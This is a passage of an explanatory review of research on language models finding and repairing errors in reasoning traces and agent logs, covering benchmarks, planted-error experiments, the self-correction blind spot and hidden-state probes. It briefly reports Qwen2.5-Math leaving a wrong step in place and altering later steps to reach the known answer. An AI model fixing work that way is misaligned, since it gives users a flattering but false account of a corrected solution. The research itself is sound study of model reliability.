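| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 | 40.7 (analogy) | 73.8 (induction) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 | 41.0 (deduction) | 73.1 (abduction) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 8.5 (abduction) | 49.4 (analogy) |
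| VersaPRM, 8B | 51.5 | 34.1 | 11.3 (deduction) | 54.2 (analogy) |

(Abduction means reasoning from an observation to its likely cause.)

The critics lost 20 to 24 points outside mathematics, while the best process reward model lost 41. VersaPRM, whose training went beyond mathematics, did nearly as well on LSR-Ben as a process reward model nine times its size. This fits the earlier explanation that process reward models depend heavily on what their labels covered. Longer traces may also have contributed to the critics' drop. Traces here average 13.7 steps, almost twice as many as in ProcessBench, and the critics scored lowest on deduction and analogy, where the traces are longest.

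For the faulty solutions, Sun and colleagues also recorded whether a model placed the error before or after the labelled location. They ran this comparison with extended reasoning switched off.

| Share of faulty LSR-Ben solutions | Flagged too early | Exact step | Flagged too late or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.7% | 40.2% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.3% | 51.3% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 46.0% | 28.0% |
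| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 16.6% | 26.7% | 56.7% |

GPT-5.5 is the weakest of the three critics by exact match, but it might be the best for backtracking, which tolerates early cuts. Cutting at the step GPT-5.5 flagged would leave an error-free prefix in about 82% of these solutions, compared with 76% for Gemini and 43% for the process reward model. The advantage depends on how early the cuts are, which these figures don't show. A checker that always flagged the first step would always leave an error-free prefix, but the prefix would be empty. Some of GPT-5.5's early flags may also be correct, if they mark flaws that the annotators missed.

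A model that judges most steps correctly can still misplace the first error, because wrongly flagging one earlier step is enough to get the location wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) measures both abilities on records of models using software tools to carry out tasks. With extended reasoning off, Gemini 3 Flash judged 78.3% of individual steps correctly but located the first error in only 55.0% of cases, while GPT-5.2-Chat scored 74.8% and 61.1%.

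## Whether reasoning models find errors better, 2025 to 2026

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, in which they often recheck a step and try another approach. The models in the 2023 experiment did not routinely do this. If this behavior means that reasoning models are good at noticing mistakes, they should do well on the test that GPT-4 did poorly on. In February 2026, researchers in Munich ran that test again.

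### The 2023 test repeated

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata gave the five BIG-Bench Mistake tasks to OpenAI's o3 and a range of open models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which some of these models named the right step or correctly reported that there was no error.

| Model | Dyck languages | Logical deduction | Multistep arithmetic | Tracking objects | Word sorting |
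|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole trace (2023) | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| Llama-70B (R1-Distill) | 35.8 | 25.0 | 78.3 | 86.8 | 29.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.7 | 66.9 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 50.7 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

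o3 averages 84%, against 40% for GPT-4. Part of that lead comes from the choice of baseline. The GPT-4 row repeats Tyen and colleagues' results with the whole-trace prompt, which was not GPT-4's best. With a plain yes or no on each step, GPT-4 averaged 53%, and with written reasoning about each step it reached 90.67% on tracking objects, about a point below o3. (One difference favoured GPT-4, which had three worked examples in its prompt, while the reasoning models had none.) A lead of 31 points over GPT-4's best prompt is still large.

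The two Qwen3-30B models give a fairer test of reasoning because they are versions of one model, and only the Thinking version writes a long trace first. It scored 48 points higher than the Instruct version on word sorting, 23 on Dyck languages and 20 on logical deduction, but less than one point higher on arithmetic and on tracking objects. The Instruct version was already far ahead of the GPT-4 baseline on those last two tasks, so much of the progress there must have come from something other than reasoning training. On word sorting, the Instruct version scored only 2.8%, about 8 traces out of 300. This is so low that it may reflect a systematic error such as miscounting the steps, in which case the 48-point gain exaggerates what reasoning adds.

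Reasoning training doesn't guarantee a high score. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, trained on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, did worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction and word sorting.

On four of the five tasks, though, the best models no longer show much of the weakness that Tyen and colleagues found. On arithmetic, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-120b and o3 all score between 90% and 91%. Models that differ so much in ability would be unlikely to score so similarly unless many of the traces they get wrong had doubtful labels or faulty questions.

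These results don't settle whether reasoning models find errors better in general. The traces are short, averaging 5 to 25 steps. The traces and their labels are also public, so some of these models may have seen them in training. PaLM 2 wrote the traces, so the newer models are checking the work of a much weaker one. The scores also combine faulty and fault-free traces, so they could hide frequent false alarms, as GPT-4's overall accuracy did in 2023.

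### Recovering from planted errors

Von Recum and colleagues then tested what happens when something goes wrong in a model's own trace. They took 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine of their open reasoning models had solved, along with 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. A program cut each trace at the step nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, introduced a disturbance there, and had the model carry on, eight times for each case. There were seven disturbances:

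- a correct next step from another model
- a paraphrase of the whole trace up to that point
- random characters scattered through the last step
- an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong next step
- an invented mathematical "fact"
- the opening of a reasoning trace on another subject

A case counted as a recovery if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models nearly always recovered from every kind of disturbance. In one example, the invented fact was a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. A 14-billion-parameter model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem.

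The team also inserted up to five wrong steps into logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 95.0% to 88.1%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model, from 63.4% to 45.6%. The smallest model would probably have failed some of these problems even without the inserted errors, since a model that has solved a problem once won't necessarily solve it every time.

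Recovery depended mostly on which model continued the disturbed trace. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when it continued traces begun by the smallest model. The smallest model recovered in 67.1% of cases when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, only slightly more than the 65.3% it recovered with its own traces.

Von Recum and colleagues think expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", are central to recovery. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces expressed doubt. This share jumped after most disturbances and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in traces that ended with the right answer. The paraphrase lowered the share to about 8%, because it removed much of the hedging and the models continued in the same confident style. Accuracy also fell more than after any other disturbance.

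That is suggestive, but a paraphrase changes much more than the amount of doubt. For three of the nine models, it also shortened the trace by about 60%. A more direct test added the word "Wait" straight after the disturbance. On logic problems disturbed at the 10% mark, this raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points when the model had strayed onto another subject, but by only 0.9 points after a wrong step and 1.1 after an invented fact. The word seems to bring a model back to its topic but does little for actual errors, perhaps because most of these models already recovered from them.

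Recovery makes traces longer. A wrong step added between 9% and 32% to the length in eight of the nine models, while a stray Wikipedia paragraph added between 53% and 665%. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so its figures are a poor measure of how much errors lengthen a trace.

These results show that a reasoning model can recover from a mistake inserted into its trace, but they don't show that it can recover from its own mistakes. In every case the model had already solved the problem, the reasoning before the mistake came from a successful trace, and the bad step came from another model.

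### Early errors and late errors

In the same experiment, disturbances near the start of a trace did more damage than those near the end. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, found by contrast that late errors did more damage than early ones in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model. They took the model's correct GSM8K solutions, altered a number or replaced an operator with its inverse (such as a plus with a minus), and had the model continue from there.

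| Steps in the solution | Step altered | Kind of error | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Number | 95.8% | 81.1% | 14.6 |
| 4 | 3 | Number | 95.8% | 66.2% | 29.6 |
| 4 | 4 | Number | 95.8% | 44.1% | 51.7 |
| 2 | 2 | Operator | 98.9% | 54.9% | 44.0 |
| 3 | 2 | Operator | 96.2% | 78.3% | 17.9 |
| 3 | 3 | Operator | 96.2% | 39.4% | 56.8 |

Zhang, Wu and colleagues infer that a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning and loses the ability to correct itself as it nears the answer. The number of steps left is a simpler explanation that also fits their figures. An operator error in step 2 lowered the score by 44 points when step 2 was the last step, but by 18 points when another step followed. An error in the last step lowered it by between 44 and 57 points, whether that step was the second, third or fourth. The last step of a school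 problem usually produces the answer, so the model has almost no room to detect the error.

A long reasoning trace leaves the model more room to recover from a disturbance. If the trace runs to 4,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), a disturbance at the 90% mark comes about 400 tokens before the original trace ended, and the model can write more than that. By then it may already have worked out the answer, whereas at the 10% mark it has little correct work to weigh against the disturbance. The two experiments also used different kinds of disturbance, and five of the seven in the Munich experiment contained no mathematical error.

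*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) helps reconcile the two findings by separating errors that a model corrected from those it bypassed, which therefore had no effect on the answer.

| Position of the error | Bypassed | Corrected | Carried through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 37.2% | 29.3% | 33.5% |
| Middle | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.4% |
| Late | 53.9% | 23.6% | 22.5% |

Models corrected late errors less often, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues would expect, but late errors did less harm overall because models bypassed more of them. This pattern weakens when the number of remaining steps is roughly constant. With three or four steps left, models carried through 29.4% of early errors, 23.1% of middle ones and 30.6% of late ones. Task difficulty mattered more than position. Models carried through 38.1% of those late errors on a set of hard puzzles and 4.8% on GSM8K. A rule such as "check the last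 steps first" may therefore suit short school problems but be wrong for a long trace.

### Long traces by reasoning models

The traces in BIG-Bench Mistake contain no abandoned attempts or second thoughts. He, Li and colleagues built DeltaBench to test critics on the longer traces that reasoning models write (*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, 2025). QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking generated its 1,236 traces, which average 4,418 tokens and cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning.

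Labelling every line of such a trace would take too long, so GPT-4 grouped the lines into sections, one per subtask, with an average of 16 per trace. Graduate annotators then judged each section. A critic has to list every faulty section, not only the first. Its score is the ordinary F1, calculated for each trace and then averaged. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged sections that are faulty) with recall (here, the share of faulty sections that the critic flags).

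| Checker, early 2025 | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| o1-mini | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |

The reasoning models did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, and o1-mini, which had led ProcessBench two months earlier, came last in this group. This looks like strong evidence that reasoning training doesn't teach a model to find errors, but the scoring may exaggerate it. The team selected traces that probably contained errors, and a critic scores zero on a faulty trace if it flags nothing. A cautious critic therefore loses many points for missed errors and gains few for raising fewer false alarms. It is also less clear what should count as an error when a trace takes a wrong turn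 and later abandons it. However, GPT-4 Turbo didn't do better simply by flagging more, since it had the highest precision as well as the highest recall.

Critics did best on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and markedly worse on those of 4,000 to 7,000. Process reward models, which score one section after another, were steadier across lengths but had lower scores overall. Most checkers were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors.

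Each of the three models that wrote the traces found fewer errors in its own traces than in those of the other two. The drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1, at 36%. Differences in how subtle the models' errors were can't explain a drop for all three, because the model with the most obvious errors should have done better on its own traces. The result suggests that models have particular trouble finding their own mistakes, which the experiments with planted errors could not show.

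The annotators also found that about 68% of the passages where a model reconsiders its work did not lead to a right answer. The share is probably lower in ordinary use, since the team chose traces that were likely to be wrong, but the result shows that a model can generate a lot of text questioning its work without finding its mistake.

None of these critics is current, so DeltaBench doesn't show how well today's reasoning models find errors in long traces, only how the first generation did. The nearest recent evidence comes from *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to mark the errors in failed traces and write a minimal repair for each. GPT-6 Astra was given the problem and the trace but not the answer. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, audited 48 of the marked positions, confirmed 42 as errors, and accepted 33 of the 42 repairs.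 After weighting to match the full set of 3,197 positions, the rates are 90% for locations and 85% for repairs.

That is far better than any result in the DeltaBench table, but the test was easier. The audit checked only whether the marked steps were wrong, not whether GPT-6 Astra had missed other errors or correctly located the first one. Every trace had failed, so the audit could not measure false alarms on sound traces, and the auditor was a model from the same company. On this evidence, current models are usually right when they point to an error in a failed trace and slightly less reliable when they fix it.

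### Hard proofs and strict judges

Results on Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad proofs from October 2025, are more favourable to reasoning models than those on DeltaBench. On naming the first faulty step, GPT-5 mini scored 60.0 and o4-mini 57.6, while GPT-4.1, which does no extended reasoning, scored 21.3. Some reasoning models also scored low, such as Qwen3-32B at 26.8.

Comparisons within single models are more informative. Pandit and colleagues found that the same model judged steps better when it reasoned for longer. When gpt-oss-120b labeled every step as right or wrong, its F1 rose from 61.5 at the low reasoning setting to 74.6 at the high one. The smaller gpt-oss-20b rose from 59.7 to 70.9, and GPT-5 also improved. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort answers from gpt-oss-20b hardly helped. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, so one careful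 reading helps more than many hurried ones.

The weaker checkers failed in the same way, by accepting nearly every step. They ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems, which suggests that a model needs some skill at a problem before it can find errors in someone else's solution.

Pandit and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own work than in the other two models' work, a result they relate to earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may just be hard to spot. In DeltaBench, by contrast, each model had more trouble with its own traces.

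They also found, encouragingly, that models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and concluded that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing one. This is a low bar, though, because a checker that accepts every step already scores the share of steps that are correct. To beat that score, a model only has to reject more bad steps than good ones.

By 2026, the strongest judges were making a different mistake, rejecting valid proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested models' verdicts on whole proofs in advanced mathematics. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. Almost all of those 95 rejections happened because it was too strict. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepted 251 invalid proofs and rejected only 17 valid ones. GPT-5.5 caught many more errors, but a correction loop that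 relied on it would also send valid proofs back for revision.

*LemmaBench* (2026) includes an example of such strictness. GPT-5 rejected a proof because step 3 contained an unjustified clause, although the proof never used that clause and GPT-5 also judged the main argument correct. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the proof. Whether GPT-5 was wrong depends on what counts as an error. Annotators who mark down any unsupported statement might well have chosen step 3 too. Deleting the clause would have fixed the problem.

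For proofs, the gap has narrowed but not closed. The best checkers no longer accept every proof, but even GPT-5 was worse at locating the first error than at judging the whole proof. The newer results for GPT-5.5 cover only judgments of whole proofs.

### Finding the failed step in agent logs

Models that work as agents leave another kind of trace, a log of commands, results and messages that can run to a hundred steps or more. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset for this task called Who&When. It holds 184 logs in which a team of agents failed to answer a question, usually one that required searching the web or reading files. A program assembled the team in 126 of the logs, which have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 come from a hand-built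 system and have up to 130 steps.

The judge has to name the decisive error, formally defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success if every later step had also been right. By this definition, the decisive error should be the first mistake, because a log with no mistakes before or after the corrected step should succeed. But the annotators were looking for the most serious mistake, which might come later. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and three of them spent 84 hours on the work, partly because they had to visit the websites that the agents had used. A judge that reads only the log can't visit them, so some of its failures may be due to missing information.

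GPT-4o did hardly better than chance. Later tests used the same logs under different conditions. *FALAT* (2026) and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) measured several judges as baselines for their own methods. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on the shorter logs and then added two newer ones.

| Judge | Exact step, shorter logs | Exact step, longer logs | Source |
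|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 15.3% | 8.8% | Zhang, Yin and colleagues |
| o1, one step at a time | – | 13.8% | Zhang, Yin and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.9% | 6.9% | *FALAT* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 18.9% | *FALAT* |
| GPT-5, one step at a time | 24.3% | 18.4% | *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* |
| GPT-5, with the ErrorProbe method | 49.2% | – | *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* |
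| GPT-5.5, whole log | 45.2% | – | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, whole log | 45.2–50.0% | – | Zhao and colleagues |

Random guessing gets 12% to 19% on the shorter logs, depending on who calculated it, and about 4% on the longer ones. Scores have risen a lot since GPT-4o, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did little or no better than GPT-5.5. With 126 logs, the margin of error is about plus or minus nine points, so the test could miss a small improvement. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* attributes the gains to the judge's capacity, not to how it was asked. Its results for GPT-5 suggest that both matter, since a better method raised the score from 24.3% to 49.2%.

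Scores may have stalled partly because of the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues cut every step to 1,500 characters, which could remove the evidence a judge needs, and the annotators' doubts about their labels limit how closely a judge can match them. For debugging, an approximate location may be enough. GPT-4o came within five steps of the labeled step in 43.1% of the longer logs when it was given the whole log.

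A larger dataset would help, but planting errors to make one can leave traces that show where the errors are. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined Who&When Pro, a successor with thousands of logs in which a program inserted the error. In logs from one of its agent systems, GPT-4.1 found the faulty step 58.8% of the time. Choosing the last step with written reasoning found it 99.7% of the time, because the insertion left no reasoning after that point. A model could therefore score well on such data by spotting this trace, without checking any of the steps.

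Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* by labelling mistakes that agents had made by themselves. Their benchmark, TRAVERSE, has 1,423 runs on software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics, some of them 200 steps long. A step counts as an error only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, which is fairer to a judge that reads only the log. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and their agreement on the step had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

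Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then looked for the same step. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use, and accuracy fell as runs grew longer. Human readers agreed fairly well, so doubtful labels can't explain most of the shortfall. Judging whether a run had failed at all was easier, but each model tended either to flag good runs or to miss bad ones. After training on such labels, a model with only 4 billion parameters located mistakes better than all six. This shows that the task can be learned, but general progress in reasoning has not been enough to solve it.

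First-error scores were higher on *AgentProcessBench*, where the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 65.8%. Its accuracy on individual steps averaged 81.6%. *AgentProcessBench* suggests that one early mistake can cause many later ones, and that the later ones are easier to spot than the original mistake.

In TRAVERSE, agents were also poor at repairing their own mistakes. After a first mistake, they completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Software engineering agents tended to miss their errors but recover anyway, because feedback from their tools exposed the problem. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong, but they lacked such feedback and stayed stuck.

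## Why a model misses an error that it can repair

The software engineering agents in TRAVERSE often missed their own mistakes, then repaired them once a tool exposed the problem. They may not have understood the task well enough to see the mistake, or they may have understood it but never rechecked what they had written. The model may also have detected the error internally without this affecting its text. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test each of these explanations. A fourth possibility, which also needs checking, is that naming the first wrong step is harder than getting a second attempt right.

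### Checking with the solution in hand

If models miss errors because they can't solve the problem, giving them the solution should help a great deal. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this on six models using 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school problems from VtG and 2,077 wrong solutions to competition problems from part of PRM800K. Because every solution contained an error, the model only had to identify the first wrong step.

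The model looked for the error under three conditions. In the first, it saw the problem and the faulty solution. In the second, it also saw a reference solution. In the third, it first used the reference to correct the faulty solution, keeping the same method and changing only what was wrong, and then looked for the error with the corrected version in view.

| First errors located (%) | VtG: no reference | VtG: reference | VtG: corrected version | PRM800K: no reference | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected version |
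|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Choosing a step at random would score 18.3% on VtG and 9.5% on PRM800K. Seeing the reference solution raised the score of every model except Qwen2.5-Math by 4 to 15 points, so not knowing the solution was part of the difficulty. But even with the solution, the best models missed more than a third of the errors on VtG and half of those on PRM800K.

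A reference solution can be hard to use because its steps don't line up with the faulty ones. On PRM800K the typical reference has three steps and the typical faulty solution has twelve. The corrected version avoids this, since it should match the faulty solution up to the first error and differ from there on. It helped Llama 3 70B most, by 12 points on VtG and 9 on PRM800K. (The paper's introduction says that more capable models gained most and its conclusion says that smaller ones did. The scores favour the conclusion.)

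A model with a good corrected version needs to do little more than compare two texts line by line to find the error, so it is surprising that no model got above 65%. In a hand-checked sample, most models' corrections were accurate more than 93% of the time. Some corrections may also have reworded correct steps, and some labels may be debatable, but part of the weakness seems to be in comparing the two texts.

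Qwen2.5-Math solved 87% of the PRM800K problems, more than any other model in the test, but it did no better than chance on VtG when it used its own corrections. It often left the wrong step in place and changed the later steps to reach the known answer. In one such case, it had solved the same step correctly when solving the problem on its own. Llama 3 70B solved only 48% of the PRM800K problems but located errors about as well as Qwen2.5-Math when neither had a reference. Across all the models, Srivatsa and colleagues found a correlation below 0.2 between solving a problem and locating the error in it.

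Being able to solve a problem isn't enough to find an error in someone's solution to it, though it may be necessary. On the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify, the checkers' ranking roughly followed their problem-solving ability, and the weak checkers accepted almost everything.

These six models are also old, and none was trained to reason at length. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, needed an automatic judge and gave Claude Opus 5.5 200 solutions from the two easier parts of ProcessBench, each with a reference solution. The model identified the exact faulty step in 85 of the 100 faulty solutions and accepted 97 of the 100 sound ones. The datasets differ, but a strong current model evidently uses a reference well.

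### The same error in someone else's message

Even a model that could recognise an error may not look for one in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by inserting the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own reply, which the model could then continue. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the stated answer is 3. The model corrected the answer to 2 when the user gave it, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

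The blind spot measures how much accuracy the model loses when the error is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) ÷ (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The measure is 0 if position makes no difference, 1 if the model never recovers from errors in its own reply, and negative if the model does better on those errors. Accuracy here means reaching the right final answer.

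Tsui ran 14 open models without extended reasoning on three sets: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted an error, and 448 PRM800K solutions with real errors by another model. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Where the error was | Trivial questions | GSM8K | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's reply, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
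| Model's reply, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, and adding "Wait" cut it by 89.3%, to about 7%. That reduction slightly overstates the effect of "Wait". On the trivial questions, "Wait" raised accuracy above its level when the error was in the user's message, and the resulting negative values offset a remaining 12-point gap on PRM800K. The models also varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 279 of the 286 errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected one.

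The same thing happened on traces from the 2023 experiment. On the task of tracking shuffled objects, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 99.6% of the time when the faulty trace was in the user's message and 9.6% of the time when the trace was in the model's own reply.

This looks like a model trusting its own work, but the two positions also differ in what usually comes next. A user's message calls for a reply, whereas a model usually stops after a reply that already contains an answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. "Wait" may work largely because a finished answer never ends with it, so the model has to write more.

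Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for a model to imitate normally leave out their false starts. In five common datasets of such answers, the median example contained none of the words that tend to open a correction, such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 and 170 of these words. Those examples are far longer, which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it.

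To test this account, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 traces by reasoning models, over 98% of them from non-mathematical sources. The blind spot fell by 76.0%. On GSM8K, accuracy with the error in the model's own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Accuracy with the error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also shrinks the blind spot, but this drop is much smaller than the gain. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without this training, which fits how often they express doubt in their traces.

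Tsui also found a sign of the effect inside two models. A language model represents each position in a text as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Tsui calculated the direction from the average hidden state for errors in the model's own reply to the average for errors in the user's message. While the model was processing an error of its own, Tsui shifted its hidden state in that direction, a technique called steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, whereas steering in a random direction left it below 3%. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden state in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

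The results above concern errors that somebody else put into the model's reply. Tsui also took wrong solutions that three small models had written themselves and moved them into the user's message, where the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that a model misses despite being able to catch them. Even this figure may be too high, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds without the model noticing the error. Many of these problems may have been too hard for the models, but moving the error made no difference in most cases.

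### A theory of growing errors

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's hidden state and use a matrix to describe the combined effect of all later steps on that disturbance. The matrix's spectral radius, ρ, indicates whether the disturbance grows (ρ above 1) or dies away (ρ below 1) under repeated application. Their central theorem is that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. The idea is that a growing error distorts the predictions the model would need to spot it.

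They report values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models, with blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. For two reasoning models, they report values of 0.81 and 0.74, with blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. Blind spots are larger in the models with higher values, but the theory behind this pattern is not coherent.

Its argument needs the model's own error to be a disturbance of the hidden state and the user's error to arrive as text. In Tsui's experiment, both arrive as the same text. A second theorem gives the strength κ that a word such as "Wait" needs in order to trigger a correction:

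κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Petrova and Vejsiu check this with ρ = 0.95, where the threshold is 0.026 and "Wait", at 0.243, passes. But by their first theorem, a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot to remove. At ρ = 1.31, where there is a blind spot, the threshold is −0.13, so any word would pass. They themselves call the threshold "vacuous" in that range. In the proof, they also derive that κ must be below the threshold and then conclude that it must be above it.

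The theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, not how large it is, so the close numerical fit they report, with a typical error of 3.2%, comes from fitting a line to the measurements. They also describe their gain over rival methods as consistent with a "guideline for theoretical papers", a description that doesn't suit a measurement. Tsui's explanation, based on training data, accounts for the same contrast between ordinary and reasoning models much more simply.

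### Signals that the text does not show

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of an error in a model's hidden state instead of its text. They had the model solve 100 mathematics problems and recorded the hidden state at the end of each trace. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that weighs the numbers in the hidden state, to predict whether the answer was wrong.

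The probe's AUROC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.95. The model's own confidence rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, scored only 0.67, because its average was nearly as high for wrong traces (4.55) as for right ones (4.87). Agreement among five separate answers scored 0.82.

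The 0.95 is the best case; the probes for four other models scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on new problems. More importantly, the probe predicts whether the whole trace fails, not which step is wrong, so it provides evidence only about detection.

It may not even be evidence that the model notices an error. A probe on the hidden state after the first step already scored 0.79, though many of the traces presumably contain no error by then. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model "knows" from the start whether it will succeed, but the probe could be detecting how hard the problem is. To rule this out, they compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, the wrong traces got higher error scores (0.48 against 0.28, over 18 problems), but in Qwen2.5-14B the difference was small (0.50 against 0.45), and in the one reasoning model they tested it disappeared.

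The claim that the text conceals the error is weaker still. It depends on a classifier that only counts words, which scored 0.59 on the first step. In one of the paper's own examples, the model calculates a week's milk by multiplying the daily amount by 30 instead of 7, an error that any reader can see in the text.

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, found that a model's uncertainty about individual tokens can help detect failures. They distinguish two kinds of failure. In one, the model commits to a wrong path early, and including later tokens makes the failure harder to detect. In the other, uncertainty builds up through the whole trace. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar difference. The signal was strongest at the first step in Qwen2.5-3B but grew along the trace in Qwen2.5-7B.

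A signal of this kind would be most valuable if it helped to fix the error. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using it, with little success:

- They steered the hidden state by removing the part that predicted an error. Accuracy rose by at most 4 points.
- They generated 12 answers to each problem and let the probe choose. For Qwen2.5-3B its choice was right 62% of the time, against 75% for a majority vote.
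- They asked the model to review its work. Reviewing every answer cost 3 points, and reviewing only those known to be wrong gained 1.
- They copied hidden states from a right trace into a wrong one. Mixing the two states equally brought Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy down to zero.

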